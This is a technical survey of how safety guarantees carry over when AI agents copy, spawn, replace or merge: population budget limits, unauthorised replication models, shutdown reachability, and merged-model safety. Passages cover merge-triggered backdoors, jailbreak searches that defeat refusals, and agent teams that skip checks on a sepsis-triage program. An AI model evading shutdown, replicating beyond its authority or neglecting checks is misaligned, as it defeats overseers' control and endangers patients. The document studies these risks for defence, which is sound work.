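Two branches are enough to show that this requirement has failed. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most $k$ traces, each cut off after finitely many steps, are enough to prove any violation. They show that one can check such a property by running $k$ copies of the system side by side, treating their combined state as one state, and proving the ordinary invariant that no bad combination can arise. This can take a lot of computation. The toy system has 16 states, so two copies have 256 combined states and five have more than a million. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes using the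 method with tools that already verify high-level designs of industrial systems.

Some violations involve more than two branches. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If $k$ descendants each publish a different share, together they reveal the secret, although any $k - 1$ of them would not. If $k$ has no upper limit, checking any fixed number of branches together can miss a violation. A single spending limit for all copies combined is also a requirement on the whole population.

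Requirements like these make it harder to combine certificates. If the specification concerns only individual systems, two separate lineages that are each safe everywhere are also safe together. But if it requires every system to have a distinct key, two lineages can each satisfy it and still violate it together, because a system in one may have the same key as a system in the other.

Instead of comparing branches, we can treat the whole population as one state. The property that all live keys differ is then an ordinary invariant, but not an inductive one. Suppose a central issuer numbers keys consecutively from 1, gives the next key to every new copy or merged agent, and has issued $n$ so far. The property alone allows a state in which some agent already holds key $n + 1$, so the next agent created would duplicate it. The induction works if we also require that no live key exceeds $n$. The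 guarantee would fail if two issuers each started from 1.

### Automata that create other automata

In *Dynamic Input/Output Automata*, Attie and Lynch (2016) developed a formal model of such populations, originally to analyse software agents that move around a network. Each component is an automaton with input, output and internal actions. Its *signature*, the list of actions it can currently take part in, may change as it runs, which can represent gaining or losing access to a tool.

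A *configuration* consists of all the automata that exist at a given moment and the current state of each. In one step of the system:

1. An action occurs, and every automaton with that action in its signature takes part. The others stay as they are.
2. The step may create new automata, each in one of its starting states.
3. Any automaton whose signature has become empty disappears.

An automaton can remove itself in this way, but it can't remove another automaton. It can only send a request, which the other may ignore. A model of an agent with a reliable off switch must therefore build compliance with shutdown requests into the agent.

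Every automaton has a unique identifier, so two copies count as two even if no other automaton can tell them apart. The model also lets a whole configuration act as a single automaton at a higher level, so one step can create an entire team. The model has no merge operation, but it can represent a merge as one step in which two automata take part in the same action, both disappear, and a new one appears. The choice of new automaton may depend on the whole configuration, so the new automaton can reflect both parents.

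### Replacing a component with one that does less

Attie and Lynch examine whether replacing a component with a more limited one can introduce new dangers. They compare components by their traces, which record a component's external actions and any changes to the set of external actions it can take part in. Suppose every trace of component $A$ is also a trace of component $B$. If the set of components is fixed, replacing $B$ with $A$ never adds a trace to the whole system, so any trace property that held before the replacement still holds afterwards.

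This can fail when the system creates components as it runs. In one of their examples (I have invented the actions), a manager accepts a task and then does one of two things.

A manager program either launches a helper that can read or edit a customer file, or opens a network connection itself without launching a helper. An engineer replaces the helper with one that can only read the file. But the manager is also new, and it launches its helper in both cases, so a single run can now both read the file and open a connection. This was impossible before, and a rule against leaking data would forbid it, even though the new helper can do less than the old one.

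A replacement can also do harm by exiting. Suppose the old helper never exits and keeps exclusive control of an action it never performs, so the action never occurs. The new helper has the same visible behaviour until it exits. Nothing then controls the action, so it can now occur.

Attie and Lynch prove that replacing created component $B$ with $A$ adds no traces to the whole system under these conditions:

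1. Every trace of $A$ is also a trace of $B$.
2. Every trace that ends with $A$ removing itself is also one that can end with $B$ removing itself.
3. After the same visible history, the new system creates the same components as the old one, except that it may create $A$ where the old one created $B$.
4. The two systems have matching initial configurations, $B$ has only one starting state, and neither $A$ nor $B$ creates anything or removes itself through an internal action.

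The new manager violated condition 3 because its decision to launch a helper no longer matched the old manager's. The condition is easiest to meet when creation depends only on visible events. In Attie and Lynch's main example, a travel service creates one agent for each customer request. The agent searches airline databases in any order, buys a ticket within the customer's maximum price, and removes itself. Replacing it with an agent that starts with the most promising databases meets all the conditions, so the new service still never exceeds a customer's maximum.

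Nobody can list all the traces of a language model, but a developer may not need to if software outside the model enforces its permissions. The developer can then let $B$ be an imaginary helper that might do anything those permissions allow, including exit at any time. A proof that the whole system is safe with $B$ also covers any real model that runs under the same permissions, provided the other conditions hold. However, the proof will fail for some systems that would be safe with any model the developer plans to use.

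Removing some of a system's traces preserves only some of its guarantees. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has fewer traces, but it reveals the secret. They also prove that removing traces never breaks a k-safety requirement, so a rule against duplicate keys would still hold.

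"Shutdown in reach" might not hold after a developer replaces a component with one that has fewer traces. Suppose the old helper may exit at any time after someone asks it to stop, and the new helper behaves identically except that it never exits. The new helper has fewer traces and can meet all of Attie and Lynch's conditions, yet nobody can shut it down. Recurring checks can fail for a similar reason, because a component that stops before its next check also has fewer traces. Attie and Lynch leave liveness to future work, so a developer who swaps in a more limited component has to prove both guarantees again.

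## Copying and spawning: limits on whole populations

Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and forks into two copies. If each copy inherits the full allowance, the pair can spend 200 units while each stays within its own limit. Ten rounds of forking produce 1,024 copies with a combined allowance of 102,400 units. A gate that only compared each copy's allowance with its parent's would accept all of them, because no copy's allowance is larger.

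Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a conservation rule under which a fork divides the parent's authority among its children instead of copying it. They prove, given stated assumptions, that this rule keeps a whole population within the authority it was originally granted.

### Dividing a budget

Let $B$ be the original grant, $c$ the total that the population has spent so far, and $b_g$ the unspent budget of an active agent $g$. The rule maintains

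$$c + \sum_{g\ \text{active}} b_g \le B.$$

This is an inductive invariant, because no permitted step can increase the left-hand side:

- When an agent spends $\delta$, $c$ rises by $\delta$ and that agent's budget falls by $\delta$.
- When an agent forks, it loses its own authority, and its children's budgets add up to at most what it had left. If it has spent 25 of 100 units, the children share 75.
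- When an agent shuts down, its unspent budget disappears and $c$ stays the same.

The property "no agent's budget exceeds 100" is also an inductive invariant, so checks on one agent at a time keep passing, but it doesn't limit the total budget across all agents.

The rule also covers non-monetary permissions. If the original agent may occupy one execution slot, two active children cannot both have a slot. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, no two active agents may hold the same permission.

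Replacing an agent works like a fork with one child, so the old version must lose its authority at the same moment the new one gains it. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to spend the same budget. Zhu and Wang interrupted their prototype at 16 points during a replacement, and it always recovered with exactly one active version.

Revoking an agent's authority must also revoke its descendants' authority. Each agent's record includes all its ancestors, and every protected action must pass through a *broker*, a program outside the agents that checks their authority. The broker refuses new actions from any agent with a revoked ancestor, so operators don't have to find the descendants first. A descendant that has been offline for a month fails the check when it next tries a protected action. Revocation cannot undo what a descendant has already done.

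Rolling an agent back restores its old code but not the budget it has used. If an agent uses 90 of its 100 budget units and its operators then restore the version from before it used them, the restored version gets a new identity and at most 10 units. Otherwise, operators could refill any budget by rolling back.

### Helpers, loans and refunds

In Zhu and Wang's scheme a parent stops when it forks, but an agent that launches helpers usually keeps working. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, therefore include the parent's own spending. If a parent $A$ has budget $B_A$, spends $c_A$ itself and gives budgets $B_1, \dots, B_n$ to its helpers, they require

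$$c_A + \sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i \le B_A.$$

This extends to all descendants by induction from the bottom of the tree. An agent without helpers spends at most its own budget. If each helper and everything below it spend at most that helper's budget, then $A$ and everything below it spend at most $B_A$. Each parent can therefore check its own allocations without knowing what the rest of the tree is doing.

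Fixed budget shares are wasteful when one helper finishes early and another runs out. In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), unused budget returns to a shared pool. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for self-improving agents, treats a child's budget as a loan that returns to the parent when the child retires.

A companion paper, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), analyses a less obvious failure with refunds. Suppose two helpers may make one payment each. The second helper makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes the payment failed and transfers its allowance to the second helper, which pays again. Then the first helper's payment goes through. The helpers have made three payments with authority for two, although their allocations never totalled more than two.

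A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because the controller still can't tell a late payment from one that never happened. The safe rule is to keep the unit reserved until the payment service proves that the payment has not happened and can no longer happen. If that proof never arrives, the population permanently loses the use of that unit.

### What the conservation proof assumes

Zhu and Wang state ten assumptions. The most demanding is probably that every action covered by the limit goes through the broker. The proof does not cover an agent with a second route to the bank account. They also assume that the ledger lists every descendant, that each descendant has exactly one parent, and that nobody rewrites past entries. A fork or replacement must happen completely or not at all. The system that classifies actions must keep every detail relevant to the limit, and new versions need approval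 from someone their proposer does not control.

The proof assumes that each agent has a single parent, so it doesn't cover merges. Most of the other assumptions are about conventional software and institutions, so the proof doesn't depend on what the agents want or how capable they are. This is a considerable advantage over guarantees that depend on a model's behaviour.

The prototype decided all 32 of Zhu and Wang's test cases correctly, but it doesn't authenticate its callers, which a real deployment would have to do. A simpler method that applied the parent's ceiling to each successor separately got 29 right. That score makes the method look better than it is, because 24 of the cases involve changes to a single agent. One of its three errors was on the copied-budget case.

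### Growth through continuing production

The conservation rule limits only the agents recorded in the ledger. Suppose a small fraction of copies are unauthorised, meaning that they violate a restriction on reproduction, for example by starting outside the approved environment. Suppose also that monitoring removes them quickly. How many unauthorised copies will there be?

A *branching process* is a model in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring, with probabilities that depend on its type. Let $b$ be the average number of unauthorised offspring per unauthorised agent. If $b < 1$, every lineage that starts with one such agent eventually dies out. Its expected size after $t$ generations is $b^t$, and the probability that any of it survives that long is at most $b^t$. With $b = 0.5$, this probability is below 0.1% after ten generations.

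The authorised agents, however, keep producing new ones. Let $H(t)$ and $U(t)$ be the expected numbers of authorised and unauthorised agents, and let each authorised agent produce $a$ authorised and $c$ unauthorised agents on average. Cadotte models this as

$$H(t+1) = aH(t), \qquad U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t).$$

If there are no unauthorised agents at the start, the solution is

$$U(t) = cH(0)\,\frac{a^t - b^t}{a - b}.$$

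Take $a = 1.1$, $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.001$ and $H(0) = 100$:

| Generation | Authorised agents | Unauthorised agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 259 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 11,700 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.38 million | 2,300 |

In the long run there is one unauthorised agent for every 600 authorised ones, so both populations grow by 10% per generation. Removing unauthorised agents faster has a limited effect. Even if none of them reproduced ($b = 0$), there would be about 1,250 at generation 100, all newly produced by authorised agents. Cutting $c$ to a tenth would also cut their number to a tenth, but growth would make up the difference in about 24 generations.

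### When the lifetime total is finite

Let the *burden* count each unauthorised agent once for every generation in which it is present. Replace $cH(t)$ with a general number $F(t)$ of new unauthorised agents per generation, so that $U(t+1) = bU(t) + F(t)$. Each new arrival counts once in its first generation and leaves $b$ expected descendants in the next, $b^2$ in the one after, and so on. Its expected contribution to the burden is therefore

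$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

Adding the contributions of all arrivals and of the agents present at the start gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U(t) = \frac{U(0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} F(t)}{1-b}.$$

The factor $1/(1-b)$ is finite, so lifetime burden is finite exactly when total new production is finite. With $b = 0.5$, each arrival adds an average of 2 to the lifetime burden.

Low production doesn't guarantee a finite lifetime burden. If the authorised population stayed at 100, it would produce 0.1 unauthorised agents per generation. Their expected number would level off at 0.2, but the burden would increase by 0.2 every generation, without limit. The burden can be infinite even when production falls to zero, if it falls too slowly. If production is $F(t) = 1/(t+1)$, the unauthorised population shrinks towards zero, but total production is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which is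 infinite. If the authorised population instead shrank from 100 by 10% per generation, total production would be 1 agent and the lifetime burden would be 2.

### Lineages that grow only together

So far $b$ has been a constant, but an agent's reproduction can depend on which other agents are present. (Agents can also influence one another's conduct, which is a separate problem.) Consider two lineages with expected sizes $x$ and $y$:

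$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t+1) \\ y(t+1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x(t) \\ y(t) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each agent leaves 0.6 successors of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind, so $x(t+1) + y(t+1) = 1.1\,(x(t) + y(t))$ and the combined population grows by 10% per generation. An evaluator who followed one kind at a time would count only the 0.6 and expect both lineages to shrink by 40% per generation.

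Cadotte points out a problem with using such a matrix to compare isolation with coexistence. In this model, 100 agents of the first kind produce 60 of their own kind and 50 of the other, even if none of the other kind existed before. To make each lineage shrink on its own, the evaluator has to set the 0.5 entries to zero, which changes how the agents reproduce, so the comparison is between two different systems.

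Cadotte's own example keeps the rules the same. Each lineage produces only its own kind but reproduces faster when the other is common, perhaps because each supplies a resource that the other needs. If the other lineage has size $x$, a lineage multiplies in each generation by

$$m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

When a lineage is alone, $x = 0$ and it shrinks by a quarter per generation. It grows once $x$ exceeds 0.5. Cadotte also simulated individual agents with random births, counting 256 agents as one unit of size. A lineage that started with 256 agents and was alone fell to about 8 on average after 12 generations, and it did not grow in any of 32 runs. When two lineages started with 256 agents each and could interact, both grew in every run, to an average of about 5,000 agents each.

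Total population does not reliably predict whether a population will grow or decline. In the model without randomness, two lineages that start at sizes 1 and 0.25 reach a combined size of about 348,000 by generation 60. Lineages that start at sizes 2 and 0.1 have a larger initial total but almost disappear, because the smaller one is too rare to sustain the other.

A guarantee is still possible for small populations. If both sizes are at most 0.25, neither multiplier exceeds 0.9, so both lineages shrink and stay below 0.25. These states form a closed class, which an evaluator can certify if the operator can ensure that the lineages start in it and that no new agents arrive from outside.

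### Alternating rules

A population can also grow when rules alternate, even if each rule alone would eliminate it. For example, a service might have two pools of agents. Under rule A, each agent in pool 2 leaves two successors in pool 1, and agents in pool 1 leave none. Rule B is the same with the pools swapped. Applying either rule twice in a row empties both pools. But if one agent starts in pool 2 and the rules alternate, beginning with A, the population doubles every generation and passes a trillion by generation 40.

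The effect persisted when Cadotte replaced every zero in the two rules with an average of 0.1 successors, so it does not depend on agents that leave no successors. In the long run, either rule alone then multiplies the population by about 0.55 per generation, while alternating them multiplies it by about 2. Of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules, 58 produce long-run growth when repeated.

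A set of rules is safe under any schedule if the agents in each pool can be given a fixed positive weight such that every rule reduces the total weight by at least a fixed percentage. The population must then decline whatever the order of the rules. For the original rules A and B, let the pool weights be $v_1$ and $v_2$. Rule A replaces an agent of weight $v_2$ with two of weight $v_1$, so the test requires $2v_1 < v_2$. Rule B requires $2v_2 < v_1$. Together these imply $4v_1 < v_1$, which is impossible for a positive weight, so the pair fails the test.

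Another option is to restrict the schedule so that each rule stays in force for at least two generations. The original population then dies out. Cadotte proves that the modified population also declines exponentially over time, although it can grow briefly after a switch.

### Selection without individual change

An average can exceed its limit even though no agent changes. Suppose there are nine low-leak agents, for which 1% of attempts to reproduce create an unauthorised descendant, and one high-leak agent, for which 51% do. The population must keep its average leak rate at or below 11%. Each low-leak agent leaves one authorised successor and each high-leak agent leaves two, all with their parent's leak rate:

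| Generation | Low-leak agents | High-leak agents | Average leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 16.4% |

This is selection in the evolutionary sense. If $p$ is an agent's leak rate and $w$ its number of successors, the average changes in one generation by

$$\bar p(t+1) - \bar p(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of successors and the covariance is positive when agents with higher leak rates tend to leave more of them. In the first generation, the covariance is 0.045 and $\bar w$ is 1.1, which gives the increase of about 4 percentage points.

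A growing population would produce more unauthorised descendants even without selection. To isolate the effect of selection, Cadotte fixed the number of attempts at ten per generation for eight generations. The expected number of unauthorised descendants was 4.8 when both types reproduced equally and 22.3 when the high-leak type left twice as many successors. An evaluator who assumed the worst rate, 51%, for every attempt would not need to track the mix of types. The resulting limit of 40.8 is valid but nearly twice the expected number with selection.

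These numbers come from a model. Showing that selection acts on a real population of agents would require evidence that the agents inherit differences and that those differences affect how many successors they leave. Cadotte notes that current AI systems generally have only some of the features the theory requires.

### Cadotte's main certificate

Cadotte's main certificate combines growth, changing rules and continuing production in one bound. It covers schedulers that choose the next rule in response to what has happened so far. Here "burden" can be any suitable measure of cost, such as the work of quarantining unauthorised agents. Let $W(t)$ be the weighted number of authorised agents. The main conditions are:

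1. There are fixed weights and a fixed $q < 1$ such that, after any history, the expected value of $W(t+1)$ is at most $qW(t) + s(t)$, where $s(t)$ limits the weight of agents admitted from outside.
2. The expected number of attempts to reproduce in each generation is at most the expected value of $W(t)$.
3. After any history, each attempt has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of creating an unauthorised descendant, and each such descendant adds at most $d$ to the burden.

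Let $b_0$ be the burden when no unauthorised descendants appear, $w_0$ the expected weight of the authorised agents at the start, and $s_{\text{total}}$ the sum of $s(t)$ over all generations. The expected lifetime burden is then at most

$$b_0 + \varepsilon d \cdot \frac{w_0 + s_{\text{total}}}{1-q}.$$

The factor $1/(1-q)$ comes from the same geometric series as before. It bounds the total number of attempts, and multiplying by $\varepsilon d$ converts that number into expected burden.

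Cadotte's example has 100 agents in two pools and no admissions from outside. Each agent makes one attempt to reproduce, and two rules determine which pool can create authorised successors. Under either rule, an agent has at most a 3/4 chance of creating an authorised successor, so $q = 3/4$ with equal weights. An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of creating an unauthorised successor, which takes 4 units of work to quarantine. In pool 2 the chance is 5% and the work is 1 unit. Combining the higher probability with the larger amount of work gives a limit of $0.05 \times 4 \times 100 / 0.25 = 80$ units.

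But neither pool has both worst values. The expected work per attempt is 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2, and using 0.05 for both reduces the limit to 20. Either rule alone would cause at most 8.75 units of expected work, but alternating them can cause about 18.3. A certificate based on separate tests of the two rules would therefore understate the possible expected work by a factor of about two.

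The limit applies to an average over possible histories, so a particular run can exceed it. For example, an expected burden of 20 units is compatible with a 10% chance of 200. The lifetime version also requires the expected number of authorised agents to fall to zero. If the service admits one new agent per generation, the lifetime total has no finite limit, but the total over any fixed period does. For 1,000 generations, that limit is about 219 units.

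The conditions are much harder to verify than the arithmetic. The same weights must work for every rule that could apply, including rules that arise when descendants inherit changes. A cap on launches, enforced outside the agents, could establish much of conditions 1 and 2 by design. But such enforcement can fail, and $\varepsilon$ measures how often it does. Condition 3 requires a limit on $\varepsilon$ after every possible history, while tests cover only some histories. Even if all attempts were independent and equally likely to fail, supporting a limit of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

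A protocol cannot fully set the cost $d$, because it can set the amount of quarantine work per unauthorised agent but not the amount of harm the agent does before quarantine. Authorised agents can also do harm that the burden does not include. Cadotte tested the mathematics in simulations but not on any deployed system, and describes checking these assumptions for real autonomous agents as an open problem.

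## Merging systems and running them together

Certified agents may become unsafe in combination, even if the number of agents is limited. A developer can merge two certified systems into one or let them work together as separate systems. A merged system is certified automatically only if the certified class $C$ contains the merge of any two of its members. Separate systems keep their own certificates, but each certificate may depend on conditions that the other system changes.

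### Averaging weights

The simplest merge of two models is a weighted average, $\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A class that is closed under averaging, meaning that it contains every such average of its members, is called *convex*.

A safe set need not be convex. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and is safe when $|w| \ge 1$. Then $+1$ and $-1$ are both safe, but their average, 0, is not. A developer could still certify the smaller class $w \ge 1$, which is convex, and merge freely within it, but this would exclude every model with a negative weight.

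Many merges are not plain averages. The merge formula given earlier adds up *task vectors*, the differences $\theta_i - \theta_0$ between fine-tuned models and their base, and can be rearranged as

$$\theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\Bigr)\theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i.$$

Adding task vectors to a base model, each scaled by a coefficient $\alpha_i$, gives a weighted average of the base and fine-tuned models only if no $\alpha_i$ is negative and they add up to at most 1. In that case, if the safe class is convex and contains the base model as well as the fine-tuned ones, the merged model is also safe. With larger coefficients, it may not be. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which is safe between $-1$ and $1$. If the base model's weight is 0 and two fine-tuned models both have weight 1, adding both task vectors in full gives 2, which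 is outside the safe range.

Real networks have a further problem, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe in their survey. Reordering the hidden units of a network leaves its behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original with the reordered version mixes units that do different jobs. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, u_1x) + v_2\max(0, u_2x).$$

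Let $x$ be the danger of a request and $f(x)$ the level of an alarm. With $u = v = (1, -1)$, the network computes $f(x) = x$. Swapping the units gives $u = v = (-1, 1)$, which computes the same function. The average of these two parent networks has only zero weights, so its alarm never sounds. A specification that depends only on behaviour accepts both parents or neither. If it accepts them and requires a working alarm, its safe set is not convex, because the set contains both parents but not their average.

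Fine-tuned versions of one base model mostly avoid this, because their units keep the positions they had in the base. They also tend to lie close together, and closeness gives a bound. Song and Zheng state it for training loss, but it holds for any smooth measure of harm $h$, such as the average probability of a harmful answer on a fixed set of prompts:

$$h\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{h(\theta_1)+h(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{\beta}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

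Here $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ can change. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the parents are a distance of 2 apart and each give harmful answers 1% of the time, the merged model gives harmful answers at most 6% of the time.

The bound extends to repeated merging. An average of averages is still an average of the original models, so if all the originals lie within a distance $D$ of one another, the extra harm never exceeds $\beta D^2/4$, however many merges follow. This is a trajectory guarantee for lineages that change only by averaging. It requires a value of $\beta$ that holds everywhere between the original models, which is very hard to establish for a large language model, so developers rely on measurements instead.

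### What merged models do

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the ones trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The attraction is that some blends know more than either parent and are less overconfident. The safety tests covered nine blends per model, with 10% to 90% of the weight on the instruction-tuned parent:

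| Model and test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Nine blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, toxicity (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 43.2 to 58.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, toxicity (higher is safer) | 60.3 | 82.8 | 57.8 to 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | 56.2 | 56.4 | 57.2 to 58.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | 60.8 | 58.4 | 60.7 to 62.5 |

If the specification required a toxicity score of at least 60, both Qwen parents would pass and all nine blends would fail. This repeats the one-number example with measured scores. Hu and colleagues conclude that no blend is less safe than the base model. Their scores contradict this, but by less than three points, which could be noise. The drop for Gemma is much too large to be noise. A blend with 90% of its weight on the instruction-tuned parent scored 58.2, 28 points below that parent.

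A merge can also keep one safety property and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse requests disguised to get past its safety training. They merged the copies with equal weights in four ways. Linear merging averages the copies' weights, and SLERP follows an arc between them. TIES drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts where the copies changed a weight in opposite directions. DARE-TIES first discards some changes at random.

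| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-rating parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of the ability to judge the level of harm. The refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the other in every layer, though the two did not point in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusing parent on less data, which shrank its largest weight changes. Three of the merging methods still got the harm level right at most 10.5% of the time. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but refused only 29.2% of attacks. One small model and one pair of skills can't establish how common this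 is, but certifying each parent for a different property clearly does not certify the merged model for both.

Some merged models remain as safe as their base models. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merges using three base models, two task vectors, four merging methods and five coefficients. One task vector came from mathematics training and the other from an "uncensored" model that no longer refuses requests. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both classified it as harmful. Before merging, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 17% and 20% of requests. Adding the mathematics vector did not increase these rates, but adding the uncensored vector raised them to as high as 54% and 61%. Mistral-7B's rate was 48% before merging, and both vectors increased it. The merging method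 made little difference, with average results for the four methods differing by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the merges with an automated search for wordings that defeat refusals, using 50 of the requests. The Llama mathematics merges mostly resisted the attack, giving harmful answers to between 6% and 12% of the requests. For the Qwen ones, the rate rose from between 10% and 24% without the attack to between 28% and 38% with it. Unmerged Qwen's rate under attack was 48%, so the merges inherited this weakness. A certificate based on fixed prompts had already overstated the safety of the parent model.

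SubSafe-Merge is a method for filtering out harmful weight changes before a merge. It compares a base model with a public version that no longer refuses harmful requests, finds the directions in which their weights differ, and removes those directions from a task vector before adding it. When the uncensored vector was added to Qwen, this filtering cut the rate of harmful answers from 46% to 18% and left the mathematics score unchanged. With a model uncensored by a different kind of training, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%. Because the filter protects against one known cause of damage, developers still have to test the merged model.

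None of the models in these merges had been deliberately prepared to make the result unsafe. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that were, which can pass safety tests individually and still produce an unsafe model when merged. A gate for merges therefore has to test the merged model itself before the merge takes effect, even when both parents have good certificates.

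Permissions are much easier to merge than weights. Even when developers have no proof for the weights, they can use a rule like the toy system's, which keeps the stricter of the two parents' reviews.

### Combining what agents can do

Even when the two systems stay separate, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," as the Gradient Institute (2025) wrote in a report on multi-agent risks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this for capabilities. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can post to a public website, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can.

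In Spera's model, each rule lists the capabilities that together produce a new one. If every rule needs only one capability, two agents together can reach only what one of them could already reach alone, so two safe agents remain safe when combined. They can become unsafe together only if some rule needs at least two capabilities. Spera found such rules in 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks.

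A team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, an unsafe set that becomes safe if any single capability is removed. An operator can list these sets once and check each new team against the list. The list can be exponentially long, but an operator can check a single team without it by working out everything the team's combined capabilities can produce, which a computer can do quickly.

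This test ignores how the agents would actually behave, so it rejects the team above even if the first agent never passes records to anyone. To approve that team, an evaluator needs a claim about the first agent's behavior and has to know when that claim holds.

### Certificates that depend on other systems

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* provides a format for such claims. Each component gets a contract that states an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that it keeps as long as the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that is guaranteed to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the policy service's own contract guarantees valid data, it covers the agent's assumption, and nobody has to examine every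 joint state of the two systems.

Difficulties start when the assumptions are circular. Suppose the policy service supplies valid data only if its record of past refunds is accurate, and the refund agent keeps that record. Each guarantee now depends on the other, so the two together don't show that either holds.

Two agents that each hold one number show when the circle is harmless. Each guarantees that its number is 0 as long as the other's is 0. If each must always equal the other at the same instant, both numbers can be 1 forever, and neither agent has broken its contract, because neither assumption ever held. But if each copies the number the other had one step earlier, and both start at 0, neither can ever be the first to change. In general, the circular argument is valid if:

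1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. Whenever both guarantees have held up to step $t$, each component keeps its own guarantee at step $t+1$.

Both guarantees then hold forever by induction, and together they form an inductive invariant of the pair. So the refund agent and the policy service are safe if the record starts out accurate and each system relies only on what the other did earlier.

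The argument does not work for liveness. If two agents each promise to reply eventually provided that the other does, both can stay silent forever without breaking their promises.

Contracts are standard for conventional software that runs in parallel but new for AI agents. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies them to teams of agents trained by trial and error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying teams of arbitrary structure from guarantees about their members. It lists contracts for language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs vary from run to run.

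A language model's safety guarantee usually rests on tests, so it also depends on an unstated assumption that the conditions shared by those tests will hold in use. Most tests involve one agent and one user, with no other agents. Two sets of experiments from November 2026 show what can happen when that assumption fails.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running the same Claude model. They were following up *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 12 tasks. In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case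 is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

The team's manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 16 fewer of the 28 cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

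More capable models did not always do worse in teams, and a model's result on one team task was a poor predictor of its result on another. On a second task, recommending news articles with many views but little misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment is suggestive at best, because another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. On the news task,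 the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

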